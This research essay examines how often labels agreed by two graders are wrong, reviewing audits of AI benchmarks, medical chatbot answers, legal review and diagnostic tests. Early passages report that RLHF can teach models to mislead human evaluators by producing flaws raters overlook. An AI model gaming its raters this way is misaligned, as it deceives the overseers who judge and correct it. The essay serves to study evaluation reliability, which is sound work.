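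Language model training may also favor mistakes that people overlook. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, and training makes the kinds of output they prefer more likely. The model learns to avoid outputs with flaws that raters notice, because those get low scores, but an output with a flaw they miss can score as well as a sound one.

Suppose that training removes 80% of the easy flaws in the example above but only 20% of the hard ones. Of the original 1,000 flaws, 100 easy and 400 hard ones remain. The model is better, because the number of flaws that both experts miss falls from about 153 to 121. But the two experts now both miss 24% of the remaining flaws, compared with 15% before.

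Software testing may have a similar effect. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing might catch faults unique to one program more easily than those that reflect common misconceptions. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested how RLHF affects human evaluators. Over 150 hours of human work, people judged outputs from before and after RLHF, and the researchers compared their judgements with known correct answers. After RLHF, the evaluators' false positive rate (how often they accepted wrong outputs) rose by 24% on reading questions and by 18% on programming problems. The researchers used widely accepted reward signals and did not set out to train the models to mislead people. The study measured individual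 accuracy rather than how often two evaluators accepted the same wrong output, and its models are now two years old. Still, if people in general accept more wrong outputs, two evaluators will probably accept the same wrong output more often.

### Does polished writing fool experts?

Oliveira and colleagues wanted to know which kinds of chatbot error people fail to notice. Three evaluators assessed answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one, and two analysts assessed the same answers before reading the evaluators' comments. The first round had ten questions about real events, the second had seven about everyday problems, and the third had six designed to mislead the chatbots, including some about things that didn't exist.

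The evaluators tended to give higher ratings to long answers with many references, even when the references were poor or irrelevant. They also blurred the criteria together, so that a score for correctness might really reflect how detailed the answer was. In one case, all three overlooked the same problem. Asked about changes to a UNESCO charter on AI education, Google's Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, but went on to list changes anyway, based on other UNESCO documents. None of the evaluators reported this. (A lenient reader might argue that the answer was acceptable, because it began with the correction.)

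The three evaluators didn't always agree on polished answers, though. For an answer about how to travel to a meeting on time, one gave the lowest score for relevance, one the middle score and one the highest. The study also reports no error rates. All three evaluators were communication researchers judging answers about health services, transport and public events. Because they were well-educated readers working outside their own field, their results may apply more to lay raters than to subject experts.

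Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) tested medically trained graders in *CLExEval*. They prepared five versions of each of 40 rare medical cases, most with some diagnostic clues removed. Two language models diagnosed all 200 versions. Two licensed physicians and two senior medical interns, working in pairs, then scored the answers from 0 to 1 on seven criteria, producing 5,600 scores.

When the cases contained the fewest clues, GPT-4o-mini's answers scored 0.881 for communication but only 0.453 for diagnostic precision. The graders could evidently recognize good writing and still mark the diagnosis as wrong. It probably helped that the rubric scored writing and diagnosis separately, and that clinicians had identified the correct diagnosis for each case in advance. An expert has a harder task when giving a single overall verdict without a known answer to compare against.

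The explanations are harder to interpret. GPT-4o-mini never scored below 0.5 for the depth of its justification, even when its diagnosis was wrong. The researchers think plausible explanations can hide clinical failures. But a doctor can reason carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion, and nobody checked whether the graders had been too generous.

The study's clearest evidence of graders passing flawed answers concerns language models. The researchers had four models score 142 answers that human graders had scored 0.25 or lower. Even when given the correct diagnosis, the models passed between 47.9% and 100% of these failures. GPT-4o-mini, the strictest overall, passed only 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses but 97% of the answers that had failed for poor reasoning about alternative diagnoses. These results cannot show how often human graders miss such flaws, because the researchers selected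 only failures that the humans had caught.

Neither study measured how often two subject experts accept the same polished mistake. The Open Proof Corpus provides better evidence that experts overlook errors, but the known cases were found because a second judge caught the error.

### When experts disagree instead

Experts sometimes have different gaps in their knowledge, and adjudication can work well when they do. To check grading reliability in *IMProofBench*, Schmitt and colleagues had several mathematicians grade the answers to 18 questions on a scale from 0 to 3. In 144 comparisons between two graders, the scores matched exactly 56.2% of the time and were within one point of each other 89.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.40.

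In some of the disagreements the researchers examined, the second grader did not know that a theorem cited by the model existed and applied to the problem. That grader marked the solution wrong, while the question's author, who knew the field better, did not. An adjudicator could resolve such a case by looking up the theorem.

Whether the adjudicator would see it depends on which disagreements trigger a review. If any difference in scores did, 43.8% of these comparisons would qualify. If only differences of two or more points did, as in the evaluation of answers about thyroid eye disease, 10.4% would.

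Whether graders make the same mistake also depends on how they respond to a theorem they don't recognize. In the cases the researchers describe, one grader rejected a genuine result and the other knew it was genuine, so they disagreed. If neither had known it, both might have rejected a correct proof. And if a model invents a plausible "well-known result", two graders who each assume the gap is in their own knowledge will both accept it.

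## How often are agreed labels wrong when a random sample is re-checked?

The most direct way to estimate how many agreed labels are wrong is to have someone re-grade a random sample of the agreed items, called an audit sample. In the larger audits below that give a usable figure, re-checkers overturned about 1% to 4% of the agreed labels. But the first verdicts in those audits came mostly from language models, and none of the audits re-checked AI outputs that two human experts had both passed.

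### The CyberGym audit

CyberGym tests whether AI agents can reproduce known security flaws. An agent receives a program's source code and a description of a flaw in it, and must write an input that crashes this version of the program but not the repaired one. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) checked whether the materials for each task fit together. For example, the description might concern a different flaw from the one in the original crash report, or the repair might be incomplete, so that a correct answer crashes both versions and fails the test.

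The graders in this audit were two runs of one language model, deepseek-flash, with the same instructions. Neither run received the other's output. They gave the same label to 1,400 of the 1,507 tasks. Two human experts separately re-examined each of the other 107, and a third decided where those two differed. (In four of the 107, both runs turned out to be wrong, which can happen when graders choose among five labels rather than two.)

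To check the shared labels, Ding and Wu drew 90 of the 1,400 agreed tasks. Within each label the draw was random, but they deliberately took a larger share of the tasks that the model had called inconsistent:

| Label from both runs | Agreed tasks | Re-checked | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency found | 1,134 | 40 | 0 |
| Repaired version still contains a flaw that fits the description | 149 | 25 | 2 |
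| Description and patch both concern another flaw | 98 | 18 | 0 |
| Misleading description | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Unrelated patch | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 1,400 | 90 | 2 |

Two reviewers independently examined each of the 90 tasks without seeing the model's labels or reasons. When a review conflicted with the model's label, the researchers went back to the source code and sometimes ran it, and they changed two labels as a result.

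The raw rate of 2.2% (two changes in 90) gives too much weight to the labels that Ding and Wu oversampled. Both changes were among the 25 re-checked tasks with an apparently incomplete repair, a rate of 8%. That rate suggests about 12 wrong labels among all 149 such tasks, or 0.85% of the 1,400.

Both changes corrected false alarms. In one task, both runs found that the selected patch was incomplete but missed a later repair already in the fixed version. In the other, both runs found a remaining flaw, but it was in a different function from the one named in the description.

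The first row matters most to an evaluator worried about joint acceptance, where both graders pass something flawed. Both runs passed 1,134 tasks, and the reviewers found nothing wrong with the 40 they re-checked. But a sample of 40 would quite often contain no errors even if several percent of the labels were wrong. Ding and Wu calculate an upper limit of about 7.5% at 95% confidence, which would be 85 overlooked inconsistencies, or about a quarter of the 338 inconsistent tasks in their final count. They warn against treating 0.85% as an upper limit.

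Even the 7.5% depends on the reviewers recognizing every inconsistency. Labels got a closer look only when a reviewer and the model disagreed, so a mistake that both reviewers repeated would have gone uncorrected.

### Product listings and plant images

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger re-check, carried out at Amazon. The dataset tests whether a model can tell if a product listing supports a claim, such as that a laptop stand is silver. The labels are "correct", "incorrect" and "unknown". For each of 12,726 listings, the researchers compared the label that the software assigned when it generated the listing with the majority vote of 21 language-model judges (seven models with three prompts each). The two matched on 11,310 listings, and an expert settled the other 1,416.

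An expert then re-checked 400 of the matching labels, 100 in each of four languages, and overturned 12 of them (3.0%). The expert was unsure about six more, which would raise the rate to 4.5% if all six were wrong. All 12 overturned labels came from the 300 listings on which at least one of the 21 judges disagreed with the majority, a rate of 4%. The expert overturned none of the 100 unanimous listings, although a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of up to about 3%. Unanimous listings were more common in the dataset than in the sample. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that 2.4% of the matching labels are wrong.

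This expert could see the majority label and had only to accept or reject it, which may have encouraged acceptance. A second annotator therefore relabeled all 400 listings without seeing any earlier verdict. Scarinci and colleagues report that this annotator contradicted the majority on only five listings and agreed with the first annotator on 395. These figures can't both be right, because if the first annotator rejected 12 majority labels, a second who differed from the first on only five listings must have rejected at least seven. The second annotator's labels therefore don't give a reliable overturn rate, though the high agreement between the two annotators suggests that the first one's verdicts were not unusual.

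In *Thinking Like a Botanist*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) relied on a weaker kind of agreement for PlantInquiryVQA, a set of questions about photographs of plants. One model described the visible symptoms in each of 24,950 images. A second model compared the descriptions with the images and flagged those that seemed wrong. Plant specialists reviewed every image with a flagged description and 5,000 images chosen at random.

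To estimate the errors that remained, another expert, who didn't know about the earlier flags, reviewed 500 unflagged images and found errors in 19 (3.8%). Only one error (0.2% of the images) was serious enough to change the recommended treatment. From this, Sakib and colleagues conclude that the whole dataset contains fewer than 100 serious errors. Their best estimate is around 40 among the 19,582 images that no specialist had reviewed, but one error in 500 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 1%, or almost 200 images.

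### When the graders were people

*How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a random re-check of labels that two human specialists had agreed on. Two researchers in language technology sorted incorrect citations in scientific texts by type of error, such as a wrong number or a claim broader than the source supports. A machine-learning expert then checked the labels they agreed on.

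In one portion of the data, the two researchers labeled 15 randomly selected citations, and the expert confirmed 83.3% of the labels they agreed on. Liu and colleagues don't give the counts, but the expert must have confirmed 10 of 12 agreed labels and rejected two. The researchers' kappa was 0.763, and kappa can't exceed percent agreement, so they agreed on at least 12 of the 15 citations. Of the possible totals from 12 to 15, only 12 can produce 83.3%. With so few items, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to almost 50%.

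In the other portion, the expert confirmed every agreed label. Each researcher had picked some of these 49 citations from those the other had written, so they were not a random sample. The writer had distorted a correct citation to produce a particular type of error, so the first "verdict" was the error the writer intended. If a second person recognized that error without being told, the label was very likely right.

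Both portions contained only incorrect citations, and each label gave the type of error. The two rejected labels therefore don't show that two people accepted a flawed citation as correct. Liu and colleagues also don't say whether the expert could see the agreed labels during the check.

A study of English general practice had a design much closer to the double grading of AI outputs, but it re-checked only one of the two kinds of agreed label. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* (Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues, 2021) had pairs of experienced general practitioners review the records of 2,064 consultations. Working separately, they looked for missed opportunities, where the patient's doctor could have made a correct diagnosis, or made it sooner. Both reviewers found one in 35 consultations, and only one reviewer did in another 172. The pair then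 discussed the consultations that either had marked, but not those that both had cleared.

This discussion covered the 35 agreed cases as well as the disagreements, so it could have overturned shared verdicts. Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues don't say whether it did, and report only the combined result for the 200 consultations that the pairs discussed (they left out seven by mistake). The reviewers agreed on a missed opportunity in 89, still disagreed about 16, and dropped the other 95, which may include some of the original 35.

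Nobody jointly reviewed the 1,857 consultations in which neither reviewer had found anything. A rough calculation suggests that they might contain about 21 missed opportunities, in addition to the 89 confirmed ones. It assumes that all 35 agreed cases were among the 89, that each reviewer alone found half of the other 54, and that the reviewers' errors were independent. Each reviewer then found 62 of the 89, and the other reviewer also found 35 of those 62, or 56%. Each would therefore overlook about 44% of all missed opportunities, and both would overlook about 19%, or 21 of about 110. The number would be higher if some missed opportunities were harder to spot than others. Re-checking a random sample of the 1,857 would have tested this estimate.

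Legal document review shows the same gap on a much larger scale. In a 2009 exercise run by TREC, a long-running series of tests of search technology, law students and contract attorneys judged whether documents were relevant to mock legal requests. The teams taking part could appeal any verdict to a senior lawyer. *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) reports that the teams appealed 2,976 of 49,285 verdicts and that the senior lawyers overturned 89% of the appealed verdicts.

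Grossman and Cormack infer that the first verdicts were about 95% accurate, because the teams had every reason to appeal verdicts they thought were wrong. But they say they didn't examine documents on which the reviewer and the teams had agreed. A team might have left a wrong verdict alone because it had made the same mistake or had never looked closely at the document. The 89% shows that the appeals were good at finding errors, but it doesn't show that they found most of them.

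*Assessor error in stratified evaluation* (Webber, Oard and colleagues, 2010) proposed that the senior lawyers instead verify a sample of the verdicts, so that researchers could estimate the error rates. Unlike appeals, a sample can include verdicts that nobody has questioned.

### Re-checks without an overturn rate

Some teams re-check agreed items but don't report how many were wrong. For AudioProcessBench, a collection of 3,872 chains of reasoning about audio clips, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had two language models mark each step as correct or incorrect. A chain passed if the models agreed on every step and on the type of any error. The researchers then drew 200 passed chains at random, and two team members reviewed them independently.

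The two people agreed with each other on more than 95% of the error positions and more than 85% of the error types. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agreement between the models is "a reliable signal". But these percentages don't show how often the people agreed with the models. Suppose that both models had overlooked an error in 20 of the 200 chains. The two people would agree perfectly whether they both found all 20 errors or both missed them, but the overturn rate would be 10% in the first case and zero in the second. The researchers needed to report how often the people contradicted the models.

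*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes another partial re-check. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, each with a label such as "letter" or "invoice". Seven undergraduates spent about two years checking whether each page fit its existing label, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure". The project lead reviewed every "no" and "unsure", but only a sample of the "yes" answers, where the student agreed with the original label. The paper's account of the procedure gives neither the size of that sample nor the number of answers the lead changed. Its estimate that 10.5% of the labels are wrong therefore doesn't show how many errors the students had accepted.

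### Why the rates differ

The audits that report an overturn rate differ in almost every respect that could affect it:

| Audit | Who had agreed | Who re-checked | Blind? | Items | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Wu | Two runs of one model | Two reviewers per task | Yes | 90 | 2 (0.85% after weighting) |
| Scarinci and colleagues | Label generator and majority of 21 model judges | One expert | No | 400 | 12 (2.4% after weighting) |
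| Sakib and colleagues | One model, with no objection from another | One expert | To earlier flags | 500 | 19 (3.8%) |
| Liu and colleagues, random portion | Two researchers | One expert | Not stated | 12 | 2 (16.7%) |
| Liu and colleagues, other portion | Writer of the error and a second researcher | One expert | Not stated | At least 32 | 0 |

An overturn rate depends partly on the re-checker's ability. In the earlier example of easy and hard flaws, two experts both missed about 153 of 1,000 flaws, nearly all of them hard. A third expert of the same ability would catch 70% of flaws in general but only about 45% of those 153, so a re-check by this expert would produce a measured rate less than half the true one. To do better, a re-checker needs something the graders lacked, such as more time, deeper knowledge or a way to run the code.

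Larson and Leach had earlier estimated, from a sample of 1,000 RVL-CDIP training pages in each of the 16 categories, that 8.1% of the labels were wrong, not counting pages that fit more than one category. When the students later went through every training page, the figure was 9.0%, and the difference is larger than chance would explain. One possible reason is that people notice some errors only after seeing many similar pages. Press releases, for example, turned up under both "news article" and "presentation".

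Re-checkers can also overturn labels that were right, which matters most when few labels are wrong. If 1% of agreed labels are wrong and a re-checker mistakenly rejects 2% of the correct ones, most of the overturned labels will have been right. Even senior experts are not fully consistent. Grossman, who had been the senior lawyer for one of the TREC requests, later reconsidered ten of her own decisions without being shown the originals. She reversed three and called two arguable. Those ten were unusually contentious, because Cormack had already questioned them, but agreed items that a re-checker wants to overturn are likely to be contentious too.

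The mix of items also affects the rate. In SynthAVE, the expert overturned 5.0% of the "unknown" labels, 2.2% of the "correct" ones and none of the 58 "incorrect" ones. A dataset with more "unknown" labels would probably have had a higher overall rate, even with the same judges and expert. A larger share of subtle flaws would probably raise the rate too, and that share can grow as AI systems improve.

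An evaluator therefore can't use one panel's error rate to estimate another's. In the invented example at the beginning, two experts both accepted 600 answers, of which 36 were flawed. Applying the CyberGym rate would give an estimate of five flawed answers, the SynthAVE rate about 14, the PlantInquiryVQA rate about 23, and the rate from the random citations 100.

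## What turns up when a model or a new panel searches the agreed items?

Most items in a random sample of agreed items have correct labels, so a random re-check takes a lot of expert time for each error it finds. People usually find more errors per item when they check items that seem likely to be wrong, such as those another model has flagged, but this targeted search doesn't by itself show how common errors are.

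In the invented example, two experts both accepted 600 answers, of which 36 were flawed. If a model flags 40 of the 600 and reviewers correctly find that 24 of those are flawed, the overturn rate among the flagged answers is 60%, ten times the true error rate of 6% across all 600. The 24 errors show that at least 4% of the whole set is flawed. But the search gives no useful maximum, because nobody has reviewed the other 560 answers, 12 of which are flawed.

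A recent check of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test for AI models, found a similar gap. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance ran 12 models on 5,406 questions and found that 63 of 69 disputed answer keys were wrong. That is 91% of the disputed keys but 1.2% of all keys. The 1.2% is a minimum, because comparing the models' answers with the key misses a wrong key when the models give the same wrong answer.

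### Errors in medical chatbot answers

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, ran a targeted search of labels that people had agreed on. They collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, including 140 from a model they had prompted to insert a factual error. They divided the answers into sections, and 20 annotators (eight medical professionals, six students in medical training and six AI researchers) marked whether each section contained an error.

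At least two annotators judged each of 1,741 sections that made some factual claim. They disagreed on 402 sections, agreed that six contained an error, and agreed that the other 1,333 did not. Adjudicating only the disagreements would have left those 1,333 sections labeled "no error".

Cecil and Freedman also had GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, judge the sections. It flagged 389 that no annotator had marked. They pooled these with the 402 splits, 35 sections where everyone had apparently missed an inserted error, and eight that annotators had marked but GPT-5 had passed. At least one general practitioner and one fact-checker then reviewed each of the 834 sections. The doctors relied on what they knew, while the fact-checkers had to search for a source. Both could read the annotators' or GPT-5's comments explaining the suspected error.

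The doctors found errors in 692 sections (83%) and the fact-checkers in 596 (71%). Cecil and Freedman don't report a separate rate for the 389 sections that only GPT-5 had flagged, but their results imply a minimum. GPT-5 flagged 592 sections in the whole pool. The doctors rejected about 62 of those flags and the fact-checkers about 78. Even if all the rejected flags were among the 389, the doctors would have confirmed 84% of those sections and the fact-checkers 80%.

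Some of the 389 sections had only one annotator, so they were not agreed items. GPT-5's reported scores imply that it flagged between 212 and 274 of the 1,333 sections that two or more annotators had passed. Even if all the rejected flags were among these, the fact-checkers confirmed at least 134 errors there and the doctors at least 150. By either standard, at least 10% of the agreed "no error" labels were wrong. The larger random audits found only 1% to 4%, although they covered different tasks and mostly involved models that had agreed.

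The true share could be much higher, because nobody sampled the sections that both the annotators and GPT-5 had passed. In the sections where annotators disagreed, GPT-5 flagged only between 45% and 61% of the errors, by the doctors' standard. If it did about as well on errors that every annotator had missed, it overlooked roughly as many of those as it found.

### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of real errors that a grader finds, and precision is the share of a grader's reported errors that are real. Cecil and Freedman calculated both against three sets of reference labels:

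| Reference labels | Who or what they scored | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed sections only | GPT-5 | 2% | 83% |
| Agreed sections plus doctors' decisions | GPT-5 | 90% | 71% |
| Agreed sections plus fact-checkers' decisions | GPT-5 | 90% | 80% |
| Agreed sections plus doctors' decisions | Individual annotators | 87% | 21% |
| Agreed sections plus fact-checkers' decisions | Individual annotators | 75% | 20% |

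When the researchers used only the agreed labels, nearly everything GPT-5 reported counted as a false alarm. It found five of the six errors on which all the annotators agreed, but it also flagged more than 200 sections that they had all passed. Once adjudicators had reviewed those flags, most of them turned out to be correct. (The precision also rose because the larger sets include the sections on which annotators had split.)

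Individual annotators found only about a fifth of the errors. Even with no tendency to miss the same errors, two annotators who each found 21% would both miss 62% and disagree on 33%, so most errors would never reach an adjudicator. Yet pairs of annotators agreed on 85% of their judgements, because most sections seemed fine to both. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does, was only 0.15.

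The medical professionals had the lowest recall, 12% by the doctors' standard, compared with 22% for the students and 37% for the AI researchers. This may be because the students and researchers had to look up at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on memory. The groups judged different sections, though, so the comparison is only rough.

Annotators also rated each answer as a whole before going through its sections. When an answer had only one or two sections and every section contained an error, annotators still most often gave it the highest overall rating. An evaluation that collects only overall ratings could therefore miss even more errors.

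GPT-5's scores may be inflated, because its output had helped determine which sections the adjudicators reviewed. Cecil and Freedman ran it nine more times with the same prompt, and its median precision fell to 82% by the doctors' standard and 81% by the fact-checkers'. Its recall fell to 67% and 74%. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model that had not contributed to the pool, had similar precision but lower recall, at 59% and 65%. Some of the new flags may have been correct, but they counted as false alarms if they fell on sections that no adjudicator had reviewed.

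### How far can the adjudicators be trusted?

The comments had a large influence on the doctors. In 65% of their judgements, they reported an error when first asked. In another 20%, they did so only after reading the comments. The question they answered at that point told them to assume that the comments were correct, so some of these later verdicts may repeat a commenter's mistake. (The doctors could also go back and change their first answers, so even the 65% may partly reflect the comments.)

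Comments can also help a doctor recognize a real error. In one answer, a chatbot listed both Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis as causes of greasy stools. A doctor saw nothing wrong until reading GPT-5's comment that ulcerative colitis usually doesn't cause them. The doctor then called it a major error and explained that ulcerative colitis affects a part of the gut well past where the body absorbs fat.

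The fact-checkers' verdicts depend less on the comments, because they had to judge each section against evidence they found themselves. But they too knew what error was suspected before they started searching. When two fact-checkers reviewed the same section, they agreed only 67% of the time. Two doctors agreed 81% of the time, but their alpha was 0.05, because they called nearly everything an error.

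Some of the disagreement between annotators and adjudicators was about what counts as an error. Under their guidelines, annotators didn't need to verify references, but the doctors' instructions listed an incorrect or nonexistent publication as an example of a minor error. So an annotator could pass an invented citation and a doctor could reject it while both followed their instructions.

The study also lacked a control group of randomly selected unflagged sections. All 834 sections had some sign of an error, and the adjudicators read in their instructions that earlier reviewers had reported errors in each excerpt. It is therefore hard to know how often they would have found "errors" in text that was fine.

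### MedExpert

To see whether other datasets had the same problem, Cecil and Freedman examined MedExpert, a collection of chatbot answers about pregnancy, maternal health and young adults' mental health. Experts had labeled its errors, but most answers had only one expert, so this was not a check of agreed labels. Doctors reviewed 65 sections that GPT-5 had flagged and the original experts had not, and found errors in 51 (78%).

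The overlooked errors varied in importance. Some concerned details such as the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, in which a doctor samples the fluid around the fetus. A claim about how much vaginal bleeding is normal after the test could have caused harm. MedExpert's makers were mainly interested in errors that might harm patients, and Cecil and Freedman say their results are not an audit of the dataset by its own rules.

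The doctors also reviewed 59 sections in which the original experts had marked an error and GPT-5 had not. They confirmed 32 of these errors, which GPT-5 had missed, and rejected the other 27. The large number of rejections suggests either that the original experts had raised false alarms or that the two groups applied different standards.

### Training data rated "flawless"

Two years earlier, OpenAI had used a model to search human ratings for errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model that writes comments on problems in AI-written answers. Much of its training data was code in which contractors had planted subtle bugs. The researchers then applied it to a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a human annotator had rated "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code.

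The search with CriticGPT uncovered hundreds of errors. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

The gap between 24% and 6% may have arisen because CriticGPT selected worse answers, or because its comments helped the contractors notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. If the gap came only from selection, two careful graders might still have disagreed about most of the flawed answers, but if it came from the comments, a second grader would have missed many of the flaws too.

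Each "flawless" rating came from one person, so these were not agreed items. If two contractors had rated every answer from the start, they would have disagreed on the 6%, and those answers would have gone to an adjudicator. CriticGPT's findings suggest that some of the remaining answers also had flaws, but the study gives no rate for them.

Critics can also lead people to reject good answers. CriticGPT reported more trivial or nonexistent bugs than human reviewers did. Contractors who started from its critiques often deleted some of the comments. Their final critiques contained fewer false claims than CriticGPT's alone, but more than critiques people wrote without it.

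Later searches have used general-purpose models instead of a specially trained critic. Cecil and Freedman gave GPT-5 a written prompt, and Yue and Vance compared MMLU's answer keys with answers from models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Researchers have also argued about the error rate in the answer key of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge introduced in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Its public version has 2,500 questions. The person who wrote each question also supplied the answer, and reviewers with graduate degrees then decided whether to approve the question. The reviewers did not have to verify the full solution, as the test's makers (the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium) explain in a 2026 paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. An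 approved answer is therefore weaker evidence than one that two experts reached independently.

The makers' selection method may also have favored wrong answers. Authors could generally submit a question only if leading AI models got it wrong, but if the author's answer was wrong, a model that answered correctly would also be marked wrong. The makers recorded more than 70,000 attempts, from which about 13,000 questions went on to human review. If the author's answer was wrong in only 3% of the attempts, and all of those passed the AI test, they would have made up about 16% of the questions reviewed.

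The published error rates cover different questions and count objections differently:

| Rate | Questions | How the checkers arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | Biology and chemistry | FutureHouse compared answers with published research |
| 15.4% | Whole public set | Students solved a sample, then discussed errors with organizers and authors |
| 18% | Biology, chemistry and health | Several experts reviewed answers, and authors could respond |
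| 25% | Biology, chemistry and health | One expert's objection was enough |

The 29% comes from FutureHouse, the research organization mentioned earlier. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and counted misleading answers as well as incorrect ones. The test's makers produced the other three figures, which they call rates of "expert disagreement" rather than error.

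The makers' 15.4% covers all subjects, so it is not a correction of FutureHouse's 29%. It comes from the second of two 200-question audits. After the first, the makers removed or revised questions with similar problems and drew a new sample. Their 18% is more comparable to FutureHouse's figure, since it covers biology, chemistry and health. It rose to 25% when they counted every question that even one expert objected to. The rule for counting objections could therefore explain about seven of the 11 percentage points between the makers' 18% and FutureHouse's 29%.

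Both rules have drawbacks. The makers found that one reviewer sometimes knew of an old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the answer and that the others had missed. Under the stricter rule, an objection from a less informed reviewer would have counted against a correct answer. But a lone objector can be the only person to notice a real mistake, and an author who responds to objections has a reason to defend the original answer. Some answers rest on the author's unpublished experiments, so outsiders may be unable to settle a dispute from the literature.

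In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts examined each question and its answer, several AI models attempted it eight times, and internal experts weighed the results. They approved 668 questions without changes. Two teams of experts independently proposed corrections to the questions that seemed repairable, and internal experts chose the final versions, producing 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remained uncertain.

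The 73% includes questions with problems in the notation or in the explanations that accompany the answers, as well as "uncertain" questions that Zhai and colleagues could not decide, so it is not the share of original answers that were wrong. Eight models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. These gains may be somewhat overstated because the models' own attempts had helped to identify the errors.

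The test's makers plan to correct it through HLE-Rolling, a separate version announced in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. They intend to update this version regularly, responding to feedback and adding new questions.

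## How far does the design overstate accuracy and distort scores?

Wrong labels matter mainly because people calculate scores from them. Medical researchers worked out much of the theory in the 1990s while debating how to evaluate new tests for infections such as chlamydia. The method they debated had the same gap as disagreement-only adjudication, and it could only raise the new test's figures. In AI evaluation, the same gap inflates some scores and lowers others.

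### Retesting only the conflicts

Researchers usually describe a medical test's accuracy with two figures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. To calculate either, researchers need to know who has the disease. Often they have only an older test, the reference test, which also makes mistakes.

Comparing a new test with a reference test can understate the new test's accuracy when the new test is the better one. If it detects an infection that the reference test missed, the result counts as a false positive. Hawkins and colleagues cite a hypothetical case in which errors by the reference test make a true sensitivity of 98% look like 67.1%.

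Laboratories tried to correct for this with discrepant analysis, also called discrepant resolution. They ran the new test and the reference test on every specimen and applied a third test, the resolver, only where the first two conflicted. If the resolver contradicted the reference test, they changed the reference result and recalculated the new test's sensitivity and specificity.

The recalculated sensitivity can't be lower than the original. Sensitivity depends on the number of hits (specimens positive on both tests) and misses (specimens positive only on the reference test). When the resolver confirms a positive result that only the new test gave, it adds a hit. When it rejects a positive result that only the reference test gave, it removes a miss. Nothing can remove a hit or add a miss, because the specimens on which the tests agreed keep their results. The same reasoning applies to specificity,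 with negative results in place of positive ones. The formulas in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* (Alonzo and Pepe, 1998) lead to the same conclusion.

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the effect with 3,000 invented specimens:

| Result | Specimens | Truly diseased |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 1,800 | 1,710 (95%) |
| Only the new test positive | 600 | 240 (40%) |
| Only the reference test positive | 200 | 30 (15%) |
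| Both tests negative | 400 | 60 (15%) |

Judged against the reference test, the new test has a sensitivity of 90% (1,800 of 2,000). A perfect resolver applied to the 800 conflicts would confirm 240 of the new test's extra positives but only 30 of the reference test's, raising the sensitivity to 98.6% (2,040 of 2,070). But 90 of the specimens that were positive on both tests are free of the disease, and 60 of those negative on both have it. Correcting these errors as well gives a sensitivity of 95.6% (1,950 of 2,040).

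Hawkins and colleagues get the 95.6% by applying the resolver to 200 randomly chosen specimens from each of the four groups. This takes 800 retests, the same number needed to resolve every conflict.

### The dispute over discrepant analysis

Laboratories had used discrepant analysis since at least 1984, but according to Alonzo and Pepe, nobody raised concerns about it in print until Alula Hadgu did in 1996. Lipman and Astles, among others, then showed that the method overstates sensitivity and specificity even when the resolver is perfect.

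Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, partly defended the method. They concluded that under conditions typical of chlamydia testing, where the reference test was cell culture (growing the bacteria in a laboratory), the method biased specificity only slightly, and generally less than relying on culture alone. The sensitivity estimate was less reliable because it depended critically on whether culture ever gave a false positive.

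Suppose that 100 of 10,000 people are infected, and that the new test and culture each detect 80% of infections, independently of each other. Both will detect 64, and each will detect another 16 alone. If neither test gives false positives, resolving the disagreements gives an estimated sensitivity of 83.3% (80 of 96) for the new test, not far above the true 80%. But if both tests are also wrongly positive for the same 50 uninfected people, the estimate rises to 89.0% (130 of 146). Those 50 are only about 0.5% of the uninfected, but more than a third of those counted as infected. If 2,000 people were infected instead of 100, the same rate of shared false positives would raise the estimate only slightly, to 83.7%.

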